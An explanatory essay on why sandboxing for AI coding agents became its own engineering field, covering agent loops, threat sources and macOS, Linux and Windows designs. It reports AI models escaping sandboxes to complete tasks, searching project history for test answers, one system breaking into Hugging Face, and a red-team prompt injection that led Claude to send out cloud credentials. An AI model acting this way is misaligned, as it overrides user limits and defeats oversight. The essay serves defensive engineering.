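# Why sandboxing became a distinct engineering discipline for running AI coding agents

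## What a coding agent does on a computer, and the isolation tools it inherited

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run commands to finish a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through it on a computer, often the developer's own laptop and often with nobody watching. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code running in it can read, change, use and contact. Engineers have built sandboxes for decades, for web pages, server programs and cloud customers. During 2025 and 2026 they began building them for coding agents in particular, and the work grew into a specialty with its own tools and research. They had designed the older sandboxes around assumptions about the code inside them that fit coding agents poorly.

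### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, carries out the commands that the model proposes. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harnesses vary enormously in size. Claude Code gives its model 43 tools. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest in the study, has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, a shell, which is a program that accepts typed commands. By its developers' own figures, it still scores in the same range as harnesses a thousand times larger on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A shell can start every other program on the machine, so the model can do a lot with that one tool.

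*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the center of OpenAI's harness. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, a description of the available tools and facts such as the current folder, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a finished answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user, which can come after hundreds of calls. Developers train models for this role. OpenAI, for example, has trained GPT-5.2 and its successors to propose shell commands.

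The model chooses the commands, but they run with the user's permissions. By default, Codex can do everything the user can do, according to *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* by Wiesen, a Codex engineer. Claude Code can likewise do anything the user can do from the command line, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* points out that the model only names an operation, and ordinary software decides whether to perform it and within what limits. The step between proposal and execution is therefore a natural place for a control.

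### A failing test

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a web application. According to Anthropic, the agent would usually run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. In this example, the machine is also missing a package that the code depends on, and the tests need a database. The agent reads the project, installs the package, runs the tests, starts a local database in a container (a packaged group of processes with a restricted view of the machine) so that the remaining tests can pass, and commits the change, recording it in the project's history.

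| Step | Files | Network | Child processes | Local ports | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project | Read the project folder | None | Search tools | None | None |
| Install the package | Write to the project folder and usually a shared cache | Package registry | Package manager and install scripts | None | Registry token, if the package is private |
| Run the tests | Read and write project and temporary files | Often none | Test runner and whatever the tests start | Connect to the database | Test database password |
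| Start the database | Store an image and the database's data | Image registry, on first use | Container software | Open one port | Database password |
| Commit the change | Write to the project's history | None until the change goes to a server | Git and its hooks | None | Signing key, or a login to upload |

Several of these steps can do more than is apparent. Installing a package can run code that came with it, before the agent uses the package. Running the tests executes the project's code, the new package's code and whatever the agent has just written. The database step goes through Docker, a widely used program for running containers, whose background service usually has administrator rights. Any program allowed to control that service can make it expose the computer's whole disk to a container, so access to Docker can amount to access to everything on the computer. A commit can also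 trigger hooks, which are scripts that Git, the program that keeps the project's history, runs automatically at certain moments. Anthropic's permissions documentation warns that running Git in an unfamiliar folder can execute that folder's hooks.

Nobody could have written the table before the task began, because the agent learns that a package is missing only when it gets an error message. Giving the agent all of the user's permissions avoids the need to plan, but those permissions cover far more than the five steps. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists keys for online services, cloud credentials, access tokens in project files and SSH keys for logging in to other computers among the secrets commonly found on a developer's machine. Commands often inherit these secrets whether or not the task needs them.

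### Where harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The second part is the blast radius, meaning everything that could suffer damage or leak if the agent went wrong. Better training has lowered the likelihood, in the company's account, while the blast radius has grown with the access people grant. Anthropic distinguishes three sources of harm:

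- **User misuse.** The person in charge directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. A developer might tell it to bypass an annoying check, or to run a destructive command that the developer does not understand.
- **Model misbehavior.** The agent does something harmful that no one asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox in order to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer plain errors, but they also find routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.
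- **Outside attackers.** Someone else reaches the agent through its tools, files or network connections, either by a conventional attack on the software around the model or by prompt injection.

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but that gets it to follow someone else's instructions. *SkillShield* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the systematic account of the indirect form, in which the text is in outside material that the agent processes. It can make a coding agent delete files or install a back door. The agent loop makes this possible because the harness adds what the agent reads to the prompt that already holds the developer's request. While fixing the test, the agent may read the project's introductory file, the new package's documentation and a bug report that any stranger could have posted. Training teaches models to give some parts of a prompt more weight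 than others, but no barrier separates the parts. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found trusted and untrusted text mixed in this way in all four of the general-purpose assistants they tested. They compare this mixing to an operating system that lets programs share one memory.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 prompt-injection attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, though contestants had the unusual advantage of being able to watch the whole conversation. Attacks in circulation look cruder. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 real attempts from the code-sharing site GitHub against five current models, once each and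 with imitation tools. Four models never obeyed the injected instructions. The fifth obeyed in about one case in five, and it was a small, fast model, the natural choice for high-volume work such as sorting every new bug report. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chances. On one benchmark, Anthropic puts the success rate against its earlier model Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses.

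An attacker's instructions can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like a routine task. Its setup steps included a request to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the legitimate user, so a filter that checks whether the agent is departing from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the attack.

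A limit of that kind works regardless of why the agent does something harmful. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, designs for an agent that has turned hostile inside its sandbox and treats the reason, whether injection or the model's own error, as immaterial. Some engineers find "hostile" too strong a word for a tool they use every day, but this disagreement makes little difference to the engineering. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, does not regard the model as hostile but still refuses to let a boundary depend on its cooperation, since a harmful command can follow from a simple misreading of the task.

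### Why the text of a command is not enough

A harness can stop a command before it runs. It can prompt the user for approval, though users become less attentive as the prompts pile up (approval fatigue). It can also compare the command's text with a list of rules, which might allow anything that begins with `git status` and refuse anything that begins with `sudo`, the usual way to run a command as administrator.

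When the agent runs the tests, the harness checks a short line such as `npm test` and finds it on the list of permitted commands. The test runner then starts other programs, which execute project files, including files the agent has just edited. None of this appears in the line the harness checked. NVIDIA explains that once a command hands control to another program, the harness can't monitor or control what happens next. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own product, saying that a rule that refuses a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* reasonably recommend such rules as protection against accidents.

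Longer lists of forbidden commands still leave gaps. Roy, at the University of Iowa, wanted an agent to build a physics simulation without reading a few confidential source files that the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, has to open. In five weeks the list grew from 14 rules to 586. Roy then classified fifteen ways in which the files' contents could still reach the agent. The command rules covered three, the sandbox around the agent's shell commands covered nine, and neither covered five. One of those five was an ordinary build command that the rules allowed, because a build carries out whatever steps its recipe file contains. Most of this classification is inferred from documented behavior in a single setup; Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes, and the rules blocked both. The disruption to ordinary work, however, was recorded. Of 64 refusals over seven weeks,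 54 blocked a line that chained several commands together when only one of them had triggered a rule.

Exemptions based on a command's text go wrong in a similar way. Claude Code lets a user exempt `docker compose` commands from its sandbox, as the database step might require. But according to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, a script that calls Docker internally does not match the exemption, so it stays in the sandbox and may fail.

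### Kernels, processes, containers and virtual machines

A limit that holds for every program has to be enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system, because every program depends on it for access to files, the network and devices. A process is a running program with its own private memory. To open a file, start another process or send data over the network, a process must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. The kernel grants or refuses the request based on the account the process runs under and any further policy that applies.

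Private memory alone therefore restricts very little. A new process normally inherits its parent's user identity and settings, and often its open files and connections, so the test runner starts with the developer's permissions and perhaps the developer's passwords. Inheritance can also limit what processes do. If the operating system starts a command with reduced permissions, every process descended from that command has the same restrictions. OpenAI's *Sandbox* applies this to Git, package managers and test runners, which inherit the limits on the Codex command that launched them. This arrangement, called a process sandbox, restricts the tests as well as the command that started them. However, in Roy's setup it could block both the agent and the compiler from reading a file, but could not identify which of the two was reading it.

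A container is a group of processes that the kernel restricts to their own folder tree, process list and network, usually with a cap on memory and processor time. It comes with a packaged set of files, so a developer can run a database in a container without installing the database on the host. The processes still make system calls to the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let them escape the container.

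A virtual machine is a simulated computer. Software called a hypervisor provides virtual processors, memory and disks, and a complete guest operating system runs on them with its own kernel. To control the host, an intruder who takes over the guest's kernel would still have to break the hypervisor or exploit a folder or connection shared with the guest. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts fast and uses little memory.

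Each of these tools was designed to contain a different kind of code. Browser makers wanted to show pages from strangers in separate tabs without letting one page read another or search the disk. They assumed the code was hostile, and they could restrict it tightly because a web page doesn't need to install software or start other programs. Prasakis places Chromium's separation of websites in the same class as WebAssembly, a portable program format whose code can use only the operations its host supplies.

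Containers descend from efforts to share one server among several tenants. FreeBSD jails, which Kamp and Watson described in 2000, let a tenant administer part of a machine while limiting the tenant's access to the host and to other tenants. Linux containers later became a standard way to package server applications. The main worry with such an application is a bug or a break-in. Its operator usually chose the program and knows which files and ports it uses, so the operator can write the limits before the program starts.

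Virtual machines are older still. In 1968, IBM released a system that ran separate computing environments on one mainframe. The Xen project, in 2003, was designed for commodity servers shared by users who do not trust each other. In 2018, Amazon's cloud division announced Firecracker, which runs short-lived customer programs in microVMs. A cloud company has to assume that any customer could be hostile, but it can isolate them because each customer brings the files it needs and has no right to anyone else's.

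A coding agent combines requirements that these designs handled separately. Its code may turn hostile, like a web page's, yet it has to install packages and start programs that no one listed beforehand, and work on the developer's real files. Wiesen ran into this problem on Windows. AppContainer, the system's native sandbox, offered strong isolation but was designed for applications whose access needs are known exactly in advance. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, could run almost any software, but it opened a separate, empty desktop without the project and tools the agent needed.

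## How agent sandboxing became a field of its own

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, OpenAI's agent ran commands in a sandbox on macOS and Linux but not on Windows. Windows users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read a file, or switch to a mode with no restrictions. Other companies were working on the same problem, and by the following summer a large software conference had a track for it.

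### From a government toolkit to a conference track

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, so it has to run agents that might do damage. It had found that existing sandboxes might run Python code securely but cut the agent off from the files or internet access it needs for a realistic task. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI published on August 7, 2025, introduced three add-ons for Inspect, its open-source testing framework. One runs groups of containers. Another builds larger simulated environments with Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, and the third provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. Testers using the accompanying guide decide separately which tools a model may use, how strongly to protect the host computer, and what the model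 may contact over the network. AISI also helped its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, adopt the sandboxes.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 20, 2025) introduced a local sandbox that limits the commands Claude Code runs on a user's machine, along with a version of Claude Code that works in a cloud sandbox. The company published the local sandbox's code and encouraged other teams to use it for their own agents.

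Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, added a sandbox on macOS in version 2.0, in late 2025. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that lists of permitted commands had given the agent more power than the company wanted. Even `find`, which locates files, was too broad. Cursor chose to restrict what commands could reach rather than write much finer rules. Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) reports that by February 18, 2026, the sandbox also covered Linux and Windows, and a third of requests on supported platforms ran inside it.

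Companies that run agents on servers might need tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. In November 2025, Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* announced Agent Sandbox, an official Kubernetes subproject for this kind of work. Docker followed on January 30, 2026 with Docker Sandboxes, which put each agent in a microVM on the developer's own computer. Prasakis thinks the late arrival of an infrastructure company as large as Docker shows how young the market is.

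OpenAI published Wiesen's account of its Windows sandbox on May 13, 2026, according to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026). About three weeks later, Microsoft announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). MXC gives developers a common way to specify what an agent may access and have Windows enforce those limits. From June 29 to July 2, AI Engineer's World's Fair in San Francisco included a track called Sandbox & Platform Engineering. Docker, which had speakers there, said that of the new disciplines featured at the event, sandboxing was "the one that hit critical mass this year".

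Small companies and individual developers had moved just as fast. In mid-2026, Prasakis's paper on the SideKernel sandbox listed 21 others. The code for most of them had first been published within about a year. Eleven give the agent a separate kernel, seven share the host's kernel by default, two rely mainly on a language runtime, and one offers both containers and microVMs. The list leaves out the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and xAI's Grok Build.

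The market is less settled than a count of 21 products suggests. The products do different jobs. One starts full macOS machines so that agents can operate graphical programs. Another, VibeBox, has code dating only from February 7 to February 18, 2026, and Prasakis could not get it to work on either of two Macs. Only five of the 21, including VibeBox, could run a terminal-based agent locally on a Mac in a microVM. Adoption also lagged behind supply. In the paper's informal survey, 26 of 68 coding-agent users were using a sandbox at the time, and a third of the 68 worked in security.

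### The options that engineers rejected

OpenAI and Cursor both started by looking for an existing sandbox to use. Their reasons for rejecting most of the candidates are the best evidence that agents pose a new problem.

On Windows, AppContainer didn't work for Codex because nobody could list in advance every program the agent would run: shells, Git, Python, package managers, build tools and whatever else the model calls. Windows Sandbox could have run all of these programs, but OpenAI would have had to set up each new desktop and connect it to the developer's real files. Windows Sandbox is also missing from Windows Home.

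OpenAI also considered integrity labels. Windows gives files and processes a level of trust, such as low, medium or high, and a process can't write to anything above its own level. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and marked the project folder low, so that the agent could write there but not to ordinary files elsewhere. This plan needed no administrator rights, but it would also have let every other low-level process on the computer, the ones Windows trusts least, write to the developer's source code. OpenAI ended up combining file permissions, dedicated user accounts and firewall rules instead.

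Cursor rejected App Sandbox, containers and virtual machines on macOS for other reasons. Apple designed App Sandbox for programs in the Mac App Store. To use it, Cursor would have had to vouch for every program an agent might run by signing it cryptographically. Some of those programs don't exist until the agent writes them, and signing them would have extended the trust placed in Cursor to the agent's own code. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, which is little help for building Mac software. Cursor judged that virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory, but it published no measurements.

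That left Seatbelt, a macOS mechanism that applies a policy to a command and every process it starts. Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, but the Chrome browser still uses it. On Linux, Cursor found several good open-source sandboxes, but none supported its `.cursorignore` file, which lists project files that the agent may not see, so Cursor used the kernel's features directly. On Windows, Cursor runs the Linux version inside Microsoft's Linux environment, because most native sandboxing tools suit browsers better than developer tools. Cursor was also working with Microsoft to get the missing native features built.

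Some of these objections aren't specific to agents. Memory use and startup time are ordinary engineering tradeoffs, and Docker later accepted them in exchange for a stronger boundary. Microsoft chose to leave Windows Sandbox out of Windows Home. The other objections arise because agents run unpredictable programs, need the user's real files and tools, issue commands that can't be trusted, and often work with nobody there to check them. Existing technology could cope if any one of these conditions were removed. AppContainer would be enough for a known set of programs, a disposable virtual machine would be enough if the agent could work on copies, and a prompt before each command might be enough if someone attentive were always at the keyboard.

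Engineers who work on servers also find agents hard to predict. AISI found it hard to predict which tools a model would need, how skilled it would be, or whether it would pursue goals of its own. In April 2026, Superuser, an online publication of the open-source infrastructure community, reported on a panel about agent sandboxes where Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA contrasted agents with microservices, the small server programs that suited Kubernetes well. An operator knows what a microservice does, but what an agent does can change with its history or with an injected prompt.

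Agents' access also grew quickly. Anthropic would once have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but a year later such access was routine.

### Old parts in new packages

Sceptics can start from the list of parts. Almost every sandbox in the chronology rests on isolation technology that engineers built for something else.

| Existing technology | What it does | Agent sandboxes that use it |
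|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Restricts a command and its child processes on macOS | Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, MXC |
| bubblewrap | Gives a Linux command a restricted view of the system | Codex, Claude Code, MXC |
| seccomp | Blocks chosen system calls on Linux | Codex, Cursor |
| AppContainer | Confines a Windows program to declared resources | MXC |
| Windows Sandbox | Starts a disposable Windows virtual machine | MXC |
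| gVisor | Puts a substitute kernel between a container and the host's kernel | Kubernetes Agent Sandbox |
| Kata Containers | Runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines | Kubernetes Agent Sandbox |

Some of the tools used to isolate agents are older than coding agents, with Seatbelt dating from 2007 and the Kata project from 2017. AISI calls running untrusted processes "a mature problem in software engineering". Docker announced that sandboxing had reached critical mass, but acknowledged in the same post that "None of this is brand-new" and described agents as "just the next workload" for isolation tools it had worked on for a decade. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) presents OpenAI's design as a combination of existing operating system parts.

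Software teams were running unpredictable code unattended long before coding agents existed. Their continuous-integration services build and test each proposed change on a separate machine. These services install packages and run project scripts, sometimes for changes submitted by strangers. The people who operate them would recognize much of the failing-test example.

Microsoft's product is the sceptics' best example. Holmwood (2026) examined its source code in *MXC Internals* and found one policy format on top of ten isolation methods, one of them not yet implemented. The default method on Windows builds on AppContainer and another option is Windows Sandbox, both of which OpenAI had rejected. GitHub's command-line agent has adopted MXC's process isolation, so AppContainer may have needed better packaging more than it needed replacing. The evidence is still thin, because Microsoft's documentation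 warns against currently treating any MXC profile as a security boundary.

The people who announce a new discipline also tend to sell products for it. Docker gave three talks at the World's Fair and used its report on the event to promote its own sandboxes. The report said that evaluation, memory and "context engineering" had also become disciplines, each with its own sessions, vocabulary and companies. A conference that runs 12 tracks a day and sells sponsorships has a strong incentive to add new subjects. A named track shows that a subject has an audience, which is much weaker evidence of a discipline than a body of knowledge would be.

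These arguments show that little of the isolation technology is new, but not that combining it for agents is routine work. Linux containers also packaged existing kernel features conveniently, and a profession grew up around securing them. The comparison with continuous integration doesn't hold for an agent running on a developer's laptop. Such an agent works on the original project and chooses its steps as it goes, while a continuous-integration service normally works on a copy and follows steps written in advance.

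Some of the new work also goes beyond packaging and changes the operating system itself. Holmwood reports that on May 26, 2026, Microsoft published documentation for a Windows function that builds a sandbox from a single description of the policy. Earlier methods required a program to assemble the restrictions piece by piece. The new function is still experimental.

When Cursor's sandbox blocked a command, the agent would often keep retrying it without asking for different permissions. The company compared agents with and without the sandbox on its internal benchmark, and rewrote the shell tool's description to explain the limits. It also changed the error output to name the restriction that caused a failure and, in some cases, to recommend asking for more access. Cursor says agents then recovered much better. An agent needs to understand why the sandbox blocked a command, or it wastes time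 or gives up on a task it could have finished. Browser makers never had this problem, because a web page doesn't need to understand why the browser refused it a file.

### Does it meet the tests of a discipline?

A discipline should have its own threat model, shared interfaces, agreed measurements, a research literature and specialists. Agent sandboxing has a recognizable threat model and a growing number of specialists. It still has competing interfaces, few measurements that compare the security of different products, and a young research literature.

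A threat model sets out who might attack, what they could do and what needs protection. Prasakis treats the agent as hostile and draws two boundaries around it. The boundary with the host protects the computer and any files the user has not shared. The boundary with the network keeps shared data from leaking out and protects outsiders from the agent. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI system under test escaped its sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. At the panel that Superuser covered, Hema Bontha of NVIDIA also warned that an agent's saved memory could carry a harmful influence into later sessions.

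Xu Wang, who founded the Kata project, compared agents to untrusted code in a public cloud. But companies give coding agents their own source code to improve, which a cloud provider doesn't do with customers it distrusts. AISI, by contrast, was mainly concerned in 2025 with accidental damage to its infrastructure, although it increasingly ran tests in which agents deliberately tried to escape, and it was researching defenses against models that might attack their sandboxes unprompted. Parts of this threat model are old, but no earlier kind of sandbox had to handle all of them together.

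Several shared interfaces exist. Kubernetes Agent Sandbox lets a program request a sandbox the same way whether gVisor or Kata Containers provides the isolation. MXC does something similar for Windows, Linux and macOS, and NVIDIA built its own agent sandbox, OpenShell, on top of it. Inspect's add-ons let several evaluation bodies share tools, and Anthropic released its runtime for others to build on. But a Kubernetes administrator and a Windows developer still describe an agent's limits in different formats, and the field has no equivalent of the common container format, which lets one packaged program run on many systems.

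Most published numbers measure convenience. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, and Cursor found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The companies counted different things among different users, so the figures don't show which sandbox is better. Prasakis ran 23 tests on five products, including one of Prasakis's own, but the tests checked whether a feature existed, not how well the boundary held. According to AI Engineer's program for the World's Fair, Kevin Orellana presented reliability results from 1,000 automated tasks in a working sandbox. The sandbox completed 88% of them, and the failures fell into 18 types. Some downloaded files arrived incomplete without any warning, and package installations failed because the network was off, with no useful error message.

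The one prominent measurement of security is SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI introduced on March 23, 2026, and describes as the first benchmark to test systematically whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes. It measures the agents' abilities in containers and does not rank the products on the market, so a company choosing among Prasakis's 21 would still have to rely largely on each product's design and its vendor's claims.

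Research on agent sandboxing is easy to find but recent. It includes the studies by Roy and by Pirch and colleagues, and SideKernel, which began as a student project at Georgia Tech. Prasakis found no earlier work that examined features such as file sharing between an agent's sandbox and the host in comparable detail. Much of the practical knowledge is still in company blogs and personal websites. In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison recommended a guide by Luis Cardoso that compares containers, microVMs, substitute kernels and language runtimes. In *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, Willison (2026) ranked running untrusted code safely among the year's most important problems. The literature on isolation itself goes back decades, and anyone who builds an agent sandbox has to draw on it.

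Many of the specialists come from that older field. Wang had worked on Kata Containers since 2017. AI Council's *2026 Talks* (2026) lists Felipe Huici as a speaker on hosting agents in very small virtual machines. He had been chief researcher at NEC Laboratories Europe before he co-founded the cloud company Unikraft. Others now work on agents specifically. Abhishek Bhardwaj, who wrote one of the 21 sandboxes on Prasakis's list, gave a two-part talk at the World's Fair on designing a cloud service for sandboxes. The track was loosely defined, though, and also included a talk about giving agents their own online identities.

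The speakers disagreed about what an agent needs. Bhardwaj described sandboxes as secure, fully functional computers. Earlier that day, Samuel Colvin had argued that many agents don't need a whole computer and would do better with a small, purpose-built language runtime. Docker's impression was that people at the sessions were still working out what a sandbox should be.

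## The case for restricting commands on the developer's own machine

On a developer's laptop, sandboxes for the best-known coding agents use the operating system to restrict the commands the agent runs, rather than giving it a separate computer or a special language runtime. Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, all offer this kind of sandbox.

The first argument for restricting commands on the developer's own machine is that the work is already there. That machine has the project with its unfinished changes, the right compiler versions, a cache of downloaded packages and, often, software that runs only on a Mac or only on Windows. An agent in a separate environment needs copies of all this, and someone has to bring its results back.

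The argument also depends on the user's technical experience. Anthropic expects the average Claude Code user to be able to read shell commands and to have installed packages from untrusted sources several times that week. Such a user can judge whether a command should be allowed to run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox can permit exceptions. Anthropic does not think this works for office workers who can't read shell commands, and it has built a stricter product for them.

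The four products have similar default rules. A sandboxed command can read most of the disk, write only to the workspace and temporary folders, and contact nothing on the network until a person or a setting allows it. Cursor is an exception on network access, since it allows connections by default to a built-in list of package registries and other development sites. Anthropic says that file limits and network limits each fail without the other. A command with open network access could send away the login keys it can read, and a command that could write anywhere could alter another program that has network access. Codex applies its sandbox by default, as Zed has since release 1.14, but Claude Code users must turn the sandbox on.

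### One command, from policy to refusal

When the agent proposes `npm test`, for example, the harness first writes a policy for the command based on the workspace's location, the user's settings and any rules from the user's employer. It then passes the policy and the command to a small launcher program, which applies the restrictions before starting the test runner, so the test runner never runs unrestricted.

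From here on the kernel enforces the policy. Every program that the test runner starts inherits the same limits and cannot remove them.

When a sandboxed test tries to write outside the workspace, the kernel returns an error such as "Operation not permitted". The test runner prints it like any other failure, and the harness adds the output to the model's prompt. An ordinary bug could cause the same error, so Cursor tells the model which restriction caused it, and Claude Code names the host when the sandbox blocks a connection.

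The agent can then ask for more access, and the products differ in how much it can get. In Zed, the agent names the particular hosts or folders it needs and gives a reason, and the user can grant access for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently. The command still runs in a sandbox, with slightly wider limits. The agent can also ask to run a command with no sandbox, but Zed's *Sandboxing* advises approving this only when the command can't work otherwise.

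Claude Code also lets the user approve a single new host while keeping the command in the sandbox. For other failures, the model can request to rerun the whole command outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user decides in manual mode, a separate classifier model decides in auto mode, and the command runs without approval in the mode that bypasses permissions. A rule the user wrote to allow a command without a prompt also approves its unsandboxed rerun, which some users may not expect. Cursor also sends such reruns to a classifier. Codex normally asks the user but can send requests to a reviewer agent instead. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* specifies that the action does not run if the review cannot be completed.

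These exits are the design's main concession to convenience. Anthropic acknowledges that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command, and that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can let a harmful command through. An administrator can close this exit in Claude Code. Blocked commands then stay blocked, and only commands that someone has exempted in advance run outside the sandbox.

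### Seatbelt on macOS, three tools on Linux

Seatbelt reads its rules from a profile, a text file written in its own policy language. A rule can name a file, a folder or a path pattern. One rule in Haugland's published profile uses a pattern to deny writes to any `.vscode` folder in the project, however deep. Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so the rule also covers folders created after the command started. A harness can write a new profile for every command with almost no overhead.

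File rules alone would not fully restrict a command on a Mac, because background services can act for other programs, and some can start an application or read the clipboard. Zed lets sandboxed commands contact only the services that development tools need. Claude Code blocks Apple Events, the messages one Mac application uses to control another.

Linux has no single equivalent, so developers combine several parts. One of them, seccomp, filters system calls. It can check which call a process is making and the numbers passed with it, but when a process opens a file, the number is only the memory address of the file's path, and the filter can't read the path itself. Seccomp can therefore block a whole type of request, such as opening a network connection, but it can't allow access to a source file while blocking access to a password file. Haugland would have preferred to filter file operations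 as they happen, as macOS does, and names this limitation as the obstacle.

Landlock can restrict access to files, and any process can use it to restrict itself without administrator rights, according to the Linux kernel documentation. In the programming example on the documentation's *Landlock* page, the program opens a folder, and the rule then applies to everything beneath it. Such a rule can cover the project folder, but it can't cover every file whose name ends in `.env`, a common name for files that hold passwords.

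Bubblewrap gives a command a different view of the disk. It relies on namespaces, the kernel feature behind containers, but uses the developer's own files instead of a container image. Codex, for example, makes the whole disk read-only except for the workspace, where a few protected folders also stay read-only. Programs still find everything at its usual path. A namespace can also cut off the network. On Linux, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in a namespace with no outside connection, so they can reach the network only through a filtering proxy.

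Landlock and bubblewrap both work on files and folders that exist when the sandbox starts, so a harness has to turn a name pattern into a list beforehand. This causes a good deal of trouble:

- **Searching takes time.** Cursor's Linux sandbox replaces each file that the user has hidden from the agent with a locked copy, and finding and replacing these files is its slowest part.
- **Searches may stop early.** OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a setting that limits how many folders deep Codex looks for files that match an unlimited pattern. A secret stored deeper than that would presumably remain readable.
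- **Patterns turn into folders.** If a Cursor user allows the agent to read only the `.md` files in a notes folder outside the project, Cursor's *Run Modes* warns that sandboxed commands can read the whole folder.
- **Missing files need stand-ins.** Claude Code protects a settings file that doesn't exist yet by putting an empty, read-only file in its place. If the session dies suddenly, the empty file stays behind, and the user's later choices no longer save.

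Paths cause another problem, because the path a user approves could refer to a different folder by the time the sandbox opens it. The gap usually lasts only a few hundred microseconds, but Zed guards against such a change because it designed its sandbox to withstand an attacker who controls all the project's files. Its harness keeps a reference to the approved folder, checks that the path still leads there, and refuses to run the command if it doesn't. Zed can't guarantee this protection for Linux commands that work on files stored on a Windows drive, although its own tests found no way to exploit the weakness.

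The companies combine these parts differently. Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback where bubblewrap doesn't work. Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp, with bubblewrap as a fallback. Bubblewrap needs permission to create namespaces, and recent versions of Ubuntu, a popular edition of Linux, block this by default because attackers have abused the feature. The user may have to install bubblewrap and adjust a system policy before the sandbox works.

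If the sandbox doesn't work, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, though a setting makes it exit instead. Zed may also run the command without a sandbox, with a warning in the command's output. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command when Seatbelt can't enforce the policy. Refusing seems the better default for an agent that works unattended, since nobody will be there to read a warning.

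### A Windows sandbox made from user accounts

No ready-made Windows sandbox suited Codex, so OpenAI built one from the permission system Windows already uses to decide who may open a file. Windows gives every user, group and login session a security identifier, or SID. Each file has a list of the SIDs that may read, change or run it, and each running process has a token that records its identity and privileges.

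A SID doesn't have to belong to anyone, so Wiesen's team invented one called `sandbox-write`. The setup program lets it write, run and delete files in the workspace and in any other folder the user has listed, but explicitly denies it write access to the workspace's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders. No other program uses this SID, so the new permissions don't open the project to anything else on the machine. Integrity labels, which OpenAI had rejected, would have opened the project to other programs.

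Codex then starts each command with a write-restricted token. Reading works as usual, but Windows makes two checks before it allows a write:

1. The account that owns the token must have permission.
2. At least one SID on a special list in the token must also have permission. The list has three entries: `sandbox-write`, the current login session, and Everyone, a built-in group that covers all users.

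When a command run from the developer's account tries to change a file in the developer's documents folder, the write passes the first check because the account has permission. Windows still refuses it, because none of the three SIDs normally has permission and the write fails the second check. In the workspace, `sandbox-write` has permission, so the write succeeds. The entry for Everyone leaves a weak spot, because a write to any folder that Everyone may change passes both checks, even outside the workspace. OpenAI's *Windows* says Codex may warn about such folders and advises users to tighten the folders' permissions.

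OpenAI wanted anyone to be able to use the first version, so it did all this without administrator rights. Adding rules to Windows Firewall generally requires those rights, so the team tried to cut off the network with environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts. The variables sent web traffic to a dead address and made Git's remote connections fail. Codex also placed dummy versions of two remote-login tools where the system would find them before the real ones.

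This stopped many ordinary tools, but environment variables only affect programs that read and follow them. Hostile code could ignore them, and so would plenty of harmless software with its own networking code. Wiesen considered the approach too weak, and the team stopped trying to avoid administrator rights.

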